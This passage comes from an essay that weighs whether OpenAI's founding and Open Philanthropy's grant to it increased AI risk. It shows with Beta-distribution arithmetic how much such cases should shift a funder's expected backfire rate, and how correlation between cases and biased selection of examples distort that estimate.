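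But evidence can reduce much of the uncertainty. The discovery that DeepMind's leaders doubted the value of language models makes it more likely that OpenAI caused these models to arrive sooner, and the tax returns make it more likely that the $30 million grant mattered. Better records of Karnofsky's time on the board would narrow the estimate of what his seat achieved. Cluelessness better describes what remains, which is how much an extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe and how bad it would be for one company to control AGI.

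Even someone who is clueless about whether to make a grant may know how to improve it. For example, a longer guaranteed term for the board seat would have been better under all three sets of assumptions in the table, provided that the director did any good.

### How much two cases should change a forecast

People who plan other attempts to reduce AI risk would like to know how often such attempts backfire, meaning that they increase the risk overall. Suppose a funder initially expects 20 per cent of them to backfire. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how firmly somebody holds such a belief. Beta(2,8) is roughly the belief of a person who has seen two attempts backfire and eight not. The expected backfire rate under Beta(*a*,*b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new backfire adds one to *a*, and each attempt that does not backfire adds one to *b*.

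One case that is certainly a backfire therefore raises the expected rate from 20 to 27 per cent (3/11), and two independent ones raise it to 33 per cent (4/12). If a case is only 70 per cent likely to be a backfire, the new expected rate is a weighted average, 0.7 × 3/11 + 0.3 × 2/11, or about 25 per cent. A case that is 20 per cent likely to be a backfire leaves the expected rate at 20 per cent.

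The size of the change depends on how much evidence the funder already had. Beta(1,4) and Beta(20,80) both give an expected backfire rate of 20 per cent, but the first is equivalent to having seen five cases and the second to having seen a hundred. One more backfire raises the expected rate to 33 per cent under the first and to about 21 per cent under the second. Few people have tried to make AI safer by building it or by funding those who do, so a backfire should change a forecast about that strategy more than a forecast about AI safety grants in general.

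OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's grant are not independent cases. Most of the grant's effects came through OpenAI, so if OpenAI made the world more dangerous, then money that helped it grow probably did too. Both decisions also involved some of the same people and relied on the idea that well-meaning people at the frontier could steer what happened there. The unexpected success of language models then made both decisions matter more. If the second case counts for only half as much as an independent one, two certain backfires give an expected rate of 30 per cent (3.5/11.5) instead of 33. If each is also only 70 per cent likely to have backfired, the rate is about 27 per cent, roughly the same as after one certain backfire.

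Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts to reduce AI risk backfire. If people go on discussing half of the backfires but only a tenth of the other attempts, they will remember ten backfires and eight others, so more than half of the cases they remember will be backfires, although the true rate is 20 per cent. People still argue about the grant to OpenAI because OpenAI became so important. A funder could have learned just as much about how often such grants go wrong from a grant of the same size to a laboratory that closed in 2019, but hardly anyone would remember that grant.

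Funders have the opposite bias when they choose their own examples. Karnofsky told his audience about two major successes, crop research and the pill, but not about the bold projects of the same period that failed or did harm. A fairer sample would include every grant a funder made in a period chosen before anyone looked at the results. Open Philanthropy could have produced one by reviewing all its early AI grants and publishing whatever it found.
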